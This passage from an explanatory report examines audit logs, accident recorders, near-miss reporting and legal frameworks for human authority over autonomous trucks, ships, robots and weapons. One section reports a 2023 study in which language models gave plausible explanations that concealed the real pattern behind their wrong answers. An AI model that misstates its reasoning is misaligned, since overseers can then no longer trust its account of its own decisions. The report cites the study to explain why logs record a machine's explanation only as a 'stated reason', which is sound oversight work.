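| 2. Controller answers | 20 | 58 | 21 | 59 |
| 3. Truck moves | 31 | 49 | 31 | 56 |

If the forger leaves 58 in place, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 59 and finds the mismatch at entry 2. If the forger replaces 58 with 59, the mismatch moves to entry 3. The checking program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works this way and reports the position of the first mismatch. It uses SHA-256, a standard function with so many possible fingerprints that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint.

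A forger with full control of the log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. Deleting the last entries is even easier, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain (*BioFirewall*, 2026). An institution can guard against both by giving the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone outside the operating team. An outsider who holds "3 entries, 49" would detect both the changed answer and a deleted last entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling software agents, suggests keeping the fingerprint in storage that nobody can overwrite.

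If the quarry sends a fingerprint of its log every hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected after an accident, so a truck should also send one as soon as it detects a collision. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries, so a company can give it to a regulator or an insurer without exposing trade secrets.

These techniques are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and adds a timestamp from a trusted outside service to show that a record existed by a certain time.

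An intact chain of records can still omit events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the integrity of what reaches its recorder but explicitly does not guarantee that everything reaches it. If someone unplugs a camera, the remaining entries will still pass every check. Comparing separate logs helps. If the trucks' records showed 60 questions and the control room's showed 58, two would be missing. A company can also have a genuine recording and still give a misleading account of it, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its report, so investigators need the right to retrieve the data themselves.

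### Why a machine's explanation is not proof

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This could be true of a robot that applies written rules, because the record could show which rule it applied. But a neural network's internal states are large sets of numbers that engineers can only partly interpret. If a language model also explains its reasons, the explanation is another output and can be wrong too.

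In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the input. If a truck's log gives "person ahead" as the reason for a stop, they can run the same software on the recorded images with the person edited out. If the software still stops the truck, the person was not necessary for that decision. The log entry includes the original sensor data and the exact software version because the test requires both. The log should keep the machine's explanation as a clue, but label it "stated reason" rather than "cause".

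### Recorders in aircraft, ships and cars

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 quantities. Other industries have chosen to keep different records.

| Recorder | What triggers it | How much it holds | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Runs throughout the flight | At least 25 hours | Accident investigators; airlines, for safety monitoring |
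| Cockpit voice recorder | Runs throughout the flight | 2 hours, or 25 on newer large aircraft | Mainly accident investigators, under strict limits |
| Ship voyage data recorder | Runs throughout the voyage | On newer units, 48 hours in protected capsules and 30 days inside the ship | The shipowner and accident investigators |
| Car event data recorder | A severe crash | Typically about 5 seconds before the crash | Depends on national law; in the US, mainly the owner or someone with consent or a court order |
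| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), under Regulation 157 | Each listed event, such as a change of control | Roughly 2,500 entries, or six months of use | Depends on national law |

A car's event data recorder continuously updates a temporary buffer and saves it only after a trigger. According to Chen and Hynd (2025) in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a project for the UK transport department, the trigger is typically a crash severe enough to deploy the airbags. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger a save. A driverless fleet that relied on this recorder could therefore lose the data on some of its worst accidents.

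The DSSAD records when the automation was in control, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it started an emergency manoeuvre. A draft UN regulation on automated driving would add detailed data around certain triggers. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposes making camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, that window would have covered all 5.6 seconds from the first detection of Elaine Herzberg to the impact.

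A recorder that saved only the last 7 seconds before a collision would not cover a wrong answer from a remote controller. If truck 17 had hit someone 20 seconds after its release, the recorder would have lost the image on which the controller based the decision. A fleet with remote staff needs a recorder that saves data at every question and every answer.

The 2,500 entries would also run out after about 560 hours of driving, or five weeks at 16 hours a day, if the truck sent 1.5 questions an hour and each one generated three entries (question, answer and release).

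Access to the records is less settled than their contents. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a connection that follows a public standard, so that the data can be read without a manufacturer's private tool. National rules still differ. OICA, the international carmakers' association, complains in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that some countries want additional data such as location.

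### The ethical black box and standards for AI logs

In 2017 Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. The recorder stores the commanded and actual position of each motor, which helps to distinguish a bad decision from a mechanical fault. It also stores the robot's clock time alongside its own in case they differ.

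The draft is weaker at recording decisions. It has a field for each decision and its reason, but the field is optional, so a robot could comply without recording any decisions. It has no dedicated field for who held authority or what a supervisor saw. Its checksum uses a non-cryptographic function, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes. These gaps are reasonable in a first draft for social robots, but a mine would have to fill them.

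Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested such a recorder on a staged accident. Volunteers played two warehouse workers who scuffled. One of them, wearing a powered exoskeleton, later fell while lifting a box alone. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and read the log. All the logged values went to zero at the time of the fall, so the investigators concluded, correctly and with high confidence, that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it.

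The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but they had low confidence in this finding because a fault had kept the muscle sensors' data from reaching the recorder. The recorder also took only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove. This was one exercise with a planned cause, but it shows that losing sensor data can matter as much as having no recorder. Rules for car event data recorders address this by requiring the recorder to store the failure of a relevant sensor.

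Standards for AI logs are at an early stage and mostly concern software. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force that defines a hash-chained log format for AI agents but includes no evaluation. ISO and IEC have also been drafting a general standard for AI system logging. A common format would let investigators compare logs from different makers' machines, though a physical machine also has to log its speed, load and brakes.

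### Investigation without blame

People who expect a detailed record to be used against them may be less willing to explain what it leaves out. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for air accident investigation, therefore makes prevention the sole objective and excludes blame and liability. Courts can still hold their own proceedings, as the Swiss court did after Überlingen.

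Safety monitoring is harder to separate from liability for automated cars. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control, not to settle liability. But Chen and Hynd note that the same record can establish that the company, rather than the person in the car, is legally liable. Because the data can serve both purposes, only rules about access can keep the two uses separate.

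People can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the injuries, if the reports reach those who need them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US confidential reporting system that followed in 1976 sends reports to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

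An automatic log records many events that nobody would report, such as repeated retries or contact that caused no damage. But suppose a controller answers "clear" and realises ten seconds later that the shape was a person, who has since stepped aside. The truck passes safely and the log records a success. Only the controller can report that near miss, so the quarry needs confidential reports as well as logs.

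Evidence that such reporting reduces accidents is limited. The US Federal Railroad Administration tried a confidential scheme for reporting close calls and said in 2012 that derailments had fallen at one of the sites, but that fall could have had other causes. Aviation became much safer while reporting spread, but it also gained better simulators, navigation and collision warnings. A single mine would struggle to measure the effect. If it averages two accidents a year and reporting halves that rate, it should expect three in the next three years instead of six. Without any improvement, it would still have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

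The main argument for reporting is therefore that it reveals faults. When a report helps engineers find a road that is wrong in the virtual map, they can correct it without waiting for accident statistics.

### Using logs to change a machine's authority

Suppose controllers have received 1,300 queries from the quarry's trucks about loose objects less than 20 cm high. They answered "proceed" every time, and the trucks drove on without causing harm. That exceeds the 1,200 harmless decisions the quarry requires, so its managers could let the trucks decide such cases alone, as long as the software and conditions stay the same. The outcomes matter more than the answers, because tired controllers might approve anything.

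Narrowing a system's authority should need less evidence than widening it. One harmful decision is enough to return that class of cases to the controllers the same day, since managers can easily reverse a needless restriction. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also advises looking for gradual changes, such as more replanning, longer tasks or more frequent interventions. These can mean that safety margins are shrinking even if no single event counts as a failure.

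A new sensor, a heavier load or a different network can also invalidate the old evidence. The survey calls for analyzing each safety-relevant change and says that a better average benchmark score does not by itself justify an update. The log should also record each change of authority, the evidence for it and the name of the accountable person.

### Privacy, secrecy, storage and unread logs

The sample entry shows that C4 took 11 seconds to answer, and a manager could use such times to rank staff. Controllers who know this may answer faster and report fewer of their own mistakes. The quarry can limit what the data is used for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC Appendix 14* (2016) sets a precedent. It covers the remote reading of tachographs, devices that record truck drivers' hours, and restricts the data collected to what identifies a potential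 infringement. Most safety reviews need only the controller's role and training, so someone outside the team can hold the list that links codes to names.

Personal data can be erased without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* chains the decisions and the fingerprints of the encrypted contents, so an operator can erase the contents after the retention period and still prove that each decision took place.

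Trade secrets are a reason to restrict who can read the full record, but an independent party can still hold it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts entries by default and can disclose them one at a time, so a company could show an investigator the entries for one collision without opening the rest of its log. Robotaxi companies still refuse to disclose how often remote staff intervene, and encryption doesn't settle whether the public should know.

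Storage limits how much video the quarry can keep. Eight cameras at 5 megabits a second produce 18 gigabytes an hour, so 40 trucks each driving 6,000 hours a year would fill about 4,300 terabytes. Keeping only the 14 seconds around each question reduces this to about 25 terabytes. Triggers that are too sensitive can undo the saving. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months. The quarry also has to store clips for its weekly random sample of decisions the trucks made alone.

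Nobody can read every entry, and Uber's supervisors rarely checked the footage of its test drivers. Simple searches can pick out cases to review, such as every truck that moved without a matching release. A named person then needs paid time to read those cases and the weekly random sample, and a deadline for acting on them. The quarry can test this review by planting a few known errors in the sample and counting how many the reader finds.

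## Rules and proposed frameworks for allocating authority

An audit trail can show who released a truck, but investigators need a rule to determine whether that person had the authority to release it. Governments and international bodies have written several such rules in the past few years. These rules are good evidence of what negotiators could agree on but weak evidence of what prevents accidents, because operators have hardly begun to use the newest ones.

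### A ship's master on shore

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should" rather than the binding "shall". It calls for "a human master responsible for a MASS, regardless of the mode of operation". The master may work on board or in a *remote operations centre* on land, but should be on board if crew or anyone else is.

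A master on board can still direct an evacuation after the radio link fails. But read literally, the rule conflicts with the duty to rescue. Under the code, even a crewless ship needs a plan for helping people in distress and a safe place for anyone it picks up. After a rescue, the ship would have persons on board but no master.

Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Two places cannot have control at once, and the ship and the centre must both display which one has it. These provisions address the fault at Überlingen, where one crew had two authorities to obey.

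The code limits each ship to one master but does not limit how many ships a master can have. A master could be busy with one ship when another has an emergency, just as a supervisor of several robots could. The code's main protection is that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may trigger a review of the approval.

Before a ship enters service, its owner must describe which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or software performs each one, and who supervises it. The country where the ship is registered, its flag state, then assesses the design, the tests and the final ship against the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that a remote centre needs certification from the flag state of each ship it operates. A centre that ran ships registered in Norway, Panama and Liberia would therefore need certification from all three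 countries.

Once the ship is in service, surveyors inspect it every year and after major software changes. The ship must store data for at least 30 days, which may be too short to reveal faults that emerge slowly.

### Responsibility without the means to act

Under the code, the people who manage an autonomous ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its functions without risk to the task. The experiments with drivers suggest that few people could do this after hours of uneventful watching. The code calls for watch duties that keep people attentive and for "ample time" to understand a situation, but it doesn't specify how much time. If a remote master needs ten minutes to work out what is happening, a ship travelling at 12 knots must keep itself safe for two nautical miles. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, start from a fixed 30 minutes.

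Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the demand for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She worked from a draft of the code, and the adopted text calls a function autonomous if it can determine actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A person can still have the right to intervene in such a function, so the contradiction seems smaller than she suggests. Her practical concern remains, because a ship whose staff must always be ready to take over may save its owner little labour.

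*The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (Leite Neves da Luz, 2026) describes the more serious problem, a "capability gap" in which a master may hold responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to exercise it. For example, the law of the sea obliges states to make masters help people in danger. A master on shore who learns of a life raft can order the ship towards it, but cannot give the help the law requires if the ship carries no rescue equipment that survivors can use without a crew.

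An override can close part of the gap. IMO's text calls for one that is simple, works immediately and is independent of the navigation system, for the same reason that engineers separate a stop circuit from the planner. An override sent from shore still depends on the radio link, so the code also requires *fallback states*, its term for safe states, for the ship to enter when it leaves its operating envelope. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one fallback state should be available at any time, since dropping anchor, for example, is not an option in deep water.

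### The experience-building phase

IMO wants to learn from the voluntary code before it makes a mandatory one. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), its safety committee is to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to develop the framework for an "experience-building phase". IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

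In *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the U.S. Coast Guard is more optimistic and expects the committee to finalise the framework in December. Under that framework, states would submit data on how they apply the code, which IMO would use to find provisions that need amending. But IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the phase is complete, according to DNV, so it could make the rules binding without the evidence it set out to collect.

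States will learn slowly if they report only the number of voyages without accidents, since 300 such voyages would still be compatible with one accident in every 100. Leite Neves da Luz would rather test transfers of command, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine trips. This seems right. If masters attempted 100 overrides and ten came too late, IMO would know within months that the rule on "ample time" needed a numerical minimum.

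### Safety cases for driverless cars

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle models before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Negotiators from Europe, North America and Asia supported both texts, but neither alone authorises automated cars to use public roads.

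UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period in which the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the member countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation needs separate national laws. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position, and China plans national rules with more detailed provisions.

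The car's software holds authority over the whole driving task while it is active. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the standard it has to meet, which is "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to demonstrate this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The warehouse robot from the engineering section could have a safety case like this:

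| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not hit a person who walks towards it in an aisle |
| Argument | It detects the person early enough to stop first |
| Evidence | The scanner detects people 4 m away, and the robot stops within 1.2 m in braking tests |
| Assumption | The floor is dry and nobody steps out from behind a rack |
| Sign that the case is wrong | A log entry shows that the robot needed 1.6 m to stop |

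The UN rules also require reports from vehicles in service, for the reason given in the last row. An argument that is sound at approval can later fail, for example in wet weather, and only operating data will reveal the failure. The vehicles must also carry a recorder for automated driving.

The third requirement is an audited *safety management system*, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and correcting hazards throughout a vehicle's life. An audit can reveal organizational problems that a track test would miss. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's car might have passed a track test by braking for a dummy on a crosswalk, but an auditor would have quickly found that the company's self-driving unit had no safety manager.

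#### Why tests alone were not enough

According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely more on these three requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Tests are still part of the evidence. The global regulation combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to the summary of UNECE's proposal.

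This choice makes sense because a fixed list of tests covers only the situations on the list, and a manufacturer that knows the list can tune its software to pass. No practical test can measure rare harms, either. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, over several years and many software versions.

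Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, makes the same contrast between a safety case and a single bright-line metric. A bright line has the advantage that nobody can argue with it, whereas a safety case depends on an assessor who is able and willing to reject a bad argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and that people had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe.

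The UN rules face the same risk while their interpretation is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspectors to apply the rules in the same way. In May 2026, an advocacy group proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A goal such as "no unreasonable risk" leaves many such questions to whoever reviews the safety case.

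Negotiators are already discussing amendments. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed harmonised audits and a recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. San Francisco's power cut shows why such a plan is needed. Each Waymo car might have had a good safety case on its own, but thousands of them shared one queue of remote staff. A paper NHTSA submitted the same month, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes remote assistance as a possible chapter, which would cover the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

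### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

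The maker must show that the system conforms before selling it, then monitor it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The user must keep the logs for at least six months.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Volvo test-track experiments suggest that awareness does little by itself, since drivers who had been told to expect failures still hit an object they were looking at. A maker could comply formally with a training slide. The article does not require makers to measure how often overseers catch deliberately planted errors, though they would have to do so to comply in substance.

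These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as managing road traffic or electricity supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft are mostly outside Article 14, but the EU intends to reflect the article's requirements in the separate rules for those sectors.

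Robots in factories and warehouses will first be covered by another law, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and is much more specific about authority. A machine that can change its own behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess some safety components that learn before they are sold. An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function where relevant, and it may not operate while that function is inactive. A remote supervisor may stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working.

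Article 14 doesn't specify a physical situation, only what a person must be able to do, so it can cover both a recruitment program and a power grid control system. The Machinery Regulation restricts what a machine may do while people are near it. For a robot, compliance with this second kind of rule is easier to check, because an engineer can test in ten minutes whether the start button works when the camera is off.

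### Judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said in UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and does not require a person to control the weapon by hand.

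A commander can therefore exercise judgment before an attack by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit. This is the authority through preset limits described earlier. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles shows why the department wanted that freedom. If a missile travels at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it 6 km away, the crew has 20 seconds, and approving each shot would use up most of that time.

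The directive requires senior officials to approve most new weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, once before development and again before use. Certain defensive systems under a person's supervision are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. Developers must test the weapons realistically against opponents who adapt, and testers must check them again if the software changes.

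It also contains a clear escalation rule. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from an operator. This is better than simply requiring human judgment, because it specifies both a trigger and the required response. Civilian operators could copy the rule almost word for word. But outsiders can't tell how well it works, because the department publishes little about its reviews or about weapons that failed them.

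### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons usually ask for *meaningful human control*, a phrase campaigners introduced in the early 2010s. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define a system as being under such control if it meets two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. For example, a quarry truck tracks its operator's reasons well if it stops for a kneeling worker but not for a tumbleweed. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for the outcome.

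On this account, a person can have control over a system without operating it. A braking system that reliably protects people is under human control if its engineers understand it and answer for it. A controller who approves 500 proposals a shift without understanding them does not help meet either condition. In the Tempe crash, the tracking condition was not met because Uber's software did not account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

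The theory is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The mine's managers want the truck to keep moving, while the survey crew wants it to stay away. The theory requires the truck to respond to "the relevant reasons" but doesn't specify whose take priority. Its conditions also have no scale, so nobody can say whether a truck that tracks the right reasons 99.7 percent of the time is under meaningful control. In 2022 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four design properties to make the idea more practical. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which rules out the capability gap.

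### Layers, grades and permissions

Other proposals start from how an organisation works. Ono's article, published by the World Economic Forum but not representing its views, divides governance into executive, system and frontline layers. In the quarry, executives might decide how much risk to accept near people, engineers would turn that decision into thresholds and stops, and controllers and workers would act within them.

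This pyramid helps identify decisions made at the wrong level. For example, a frontline shift manager who raises the trucks' threshold to clear a queue is making an executive decision. But the pyramid doesn't include a method for setting the threshold, and authority can still shift between levels. Executives who set a production target that the trucks can only meet by ignoring dust have changed the risk policy without formally revising it.

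Robotics researchers have proposed tying a robot's authority to *graded trustworthiness*, so that it gets more freedom as evidence of its reliability accumulates and loses it when conditions worsen. The continuous permission checks in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* are one version of this. But a single grade, like a single level of autonomy, could hide a robot's poor recognition of people if it navigates well.

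A related idea is to separate *capability* from *permission*. A licensed crane driver still needs permission to work on a particular site on a particular day, and *ARC* draws the same distinction for robots. An engineer may need months to change what a robot can do, but a site manager can withdraw its permission in a second, before anyone knows what went wrong. The separation also guards against the common argument that a machine should have more authority because a new model scored better. Permission still has to depend on evidence of capability, or the site could authorise a robot that cannot do the job.

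### Who may restart a stopped robot

Applying these similar-sounding frameworks to one decision, whether to restart a stopped warehouse robot, shows how they differ. Suppose the robot stopped because its scanner detected a person, and the scanner now shows a clear aisle. A technician may be kneeling behind a rack to repair the robot's charging point, out of view of the remote supervisor's camera. The ship, car and weapon rules do not govern warehouses, so their rows in the table are analogies.

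| Framework | Who may restart the robot | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ship code | The responsible person or an operator under their command | No remote start while authorised people service the machine |
| UN driving rules | Whoever the safety case allows, including the software | The maker has shown that restarting poses no unreasonable risk |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not specified | A person can intervene and halt the robot |
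| Machinery Regulation | The robot or the supervisor | No hazardous situation results; a remote supervisor can see the area |
| Directive 3000.09 | The robot within preset limits, otherwise an operator | The restart stays within the commander's intentions |
| Meaningful human control | Not specified | The restart responds to the reason for the stop, and someone understands the risk and answers for it |
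| Ono's three layers | Probably frontline staff | They follow the policy set above them |
| Graded trustworthiness | The robot, if its present grade is high enough | The grade falls when people may be near |
| Capability and permission | Whoever has permission at this site | Seeing a clear aisle is not enough |

The Machinery Regulation is the clearest on this case. It does not allow a remote restart, because the supervisor cannot see behind the rack. It allows an automatic restart only if that does not create a hazardous situation, and here it might, so someone has to walk over and look. Had EU law applied in Western Australia, the same rule would have kept the two mine trucks there from resuming while staff were about to board them.

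The ship code forbids a remote start while authorised people work on the machinery. If the technician were behind the rack looking for a dropped phone, that provision would not apply, and the operator would have to rely on the general risk assessment.

Article 14 protects the technician least. The supervisor could restart the robot and still comply with it, as long as they could stop the robot again. At full speed, the robot travels 4.2 m before a remote supervisor's stop takes effect, and the technician may be much closer than that.

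A safety case could even support an automatic restart. If someone is hidden in one of every 10,000 restarts and the robot would hit that person one time in ten, then at 200 restarts a day it would hit someone about once every 500 days. An assessor would have to decide whether that risk is unreasonable, and would probably decide that it is. If better sensors reduced the figure to once in 500 years, the assessor might decide otherwise. A safety case can take account of such improvements, whereas a rule that always sends a person to look cannot. However, the result depends on the manufacturer's estimates of how often someone is hidden and how often the robot would hit them.

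Whether the remaining proposals would stop the restart depends on details the operator has to add. Graded trustworthiness would stop it only if the robot's grade took hidden spaces into account. Separating capability from permission would stop it if the site had withdrawn permission when the repair began, as a lock on a power switch does. Ono's layers would at least show whose job it was to write that rule.

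### A clear duty, or blame without control

These texts differ most sharply on whether to name a responsible person. The ship code names one on principle, and there is a good case for doing so. When five people share responsibility for an unsafe restart procedure, each can assume that another will correct it. A named master has a reason to ask questions before sailing and can refuse to sail if the answers are bad.

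The objection is that the person named as responsible may have no real control over the machine. Leite Neves da Luz argues that designating someone cannot secure responsibility unless the surrounding system lets them understand, challenge and override the machine. A master who receives three alerts at once over a failing link would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

In road driving, opinion has moved away from holding the person in the vehicle responsible. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. This position is expected because the FIA represents motorists, but it is also consistent with the experiments. Once fully in force, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will go further by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car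 drives itself and placing the duties on the authorised company.

Moving responsibility to a company avoids scapegoating an individual, but it can again leave nobody in particular obliged to act. European aviation partly solves this problem by requiring airlines to appoint an *accountable manager* with the authority to ensure that the company can pay for all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. This manager does not fly the aircraft but can hire a second controller, ground the fleet or delay a route, decisions that a tired controller in Zurich could not make.

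A framework can therefore hold the frontline operator responsible for using the time, information and controls provided, and the executive responsible for whether those were adequate. For example, a remote supervisor who restarts the robot against a clear rule is at fault. But the executive is at fault if the camera never covered the space behind the rack and the company expected 40 restarts an hour.

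### What has been tried in operation

The EU's restart provision is the simplest of these rules and has the longest history. It comes from the Machinery Directive of 2006, and factories have worked under it for well over a decade. Nobody can say how many injuries it has prevented, because it was introduced together with many other requirements.

In driving, UN Regulation 157 has required safety management audits for automated lane keeping since 2021, though few cars with that function are on the road. The IMO's ship code is only months old. The IMO reports a growing number of successful trials of crewless or remotely operated ships, but most took place before the code existed, so they tested the ships and not the code's division of authority.

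Of the proposals, separating capability from permission is closest to existing practice. Australian mines have for years let their trucks drive themselves only inside an autonomous operating zone, regardless of what the trucks could do outside it, although collisions still happen inside the zone. Researchers have used meaningful human control to analyse automated driving and past accidents. No published trial appears to have compared a fleet run by the two conditions of meaningful human control, by Ono's layers or by a trustworthiness grade with one run under the operator's previous rules.

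A company with two similar warehouses could easily start such a trial. It could send a worker to check every stopped robot in one warehouse and let remote supervisors restart robots in the other whenever their cameras cover the whole area. If each warehouse has 40 such stops a day and a visit takes five minutes, the first would spend 200 minutes a day on visits. Within a week, the company would know how much extra staff time the stricter rule requires. Injuries would be too rare to compare, so the company would have to count how often a robot was restarted with someone standing in its path.
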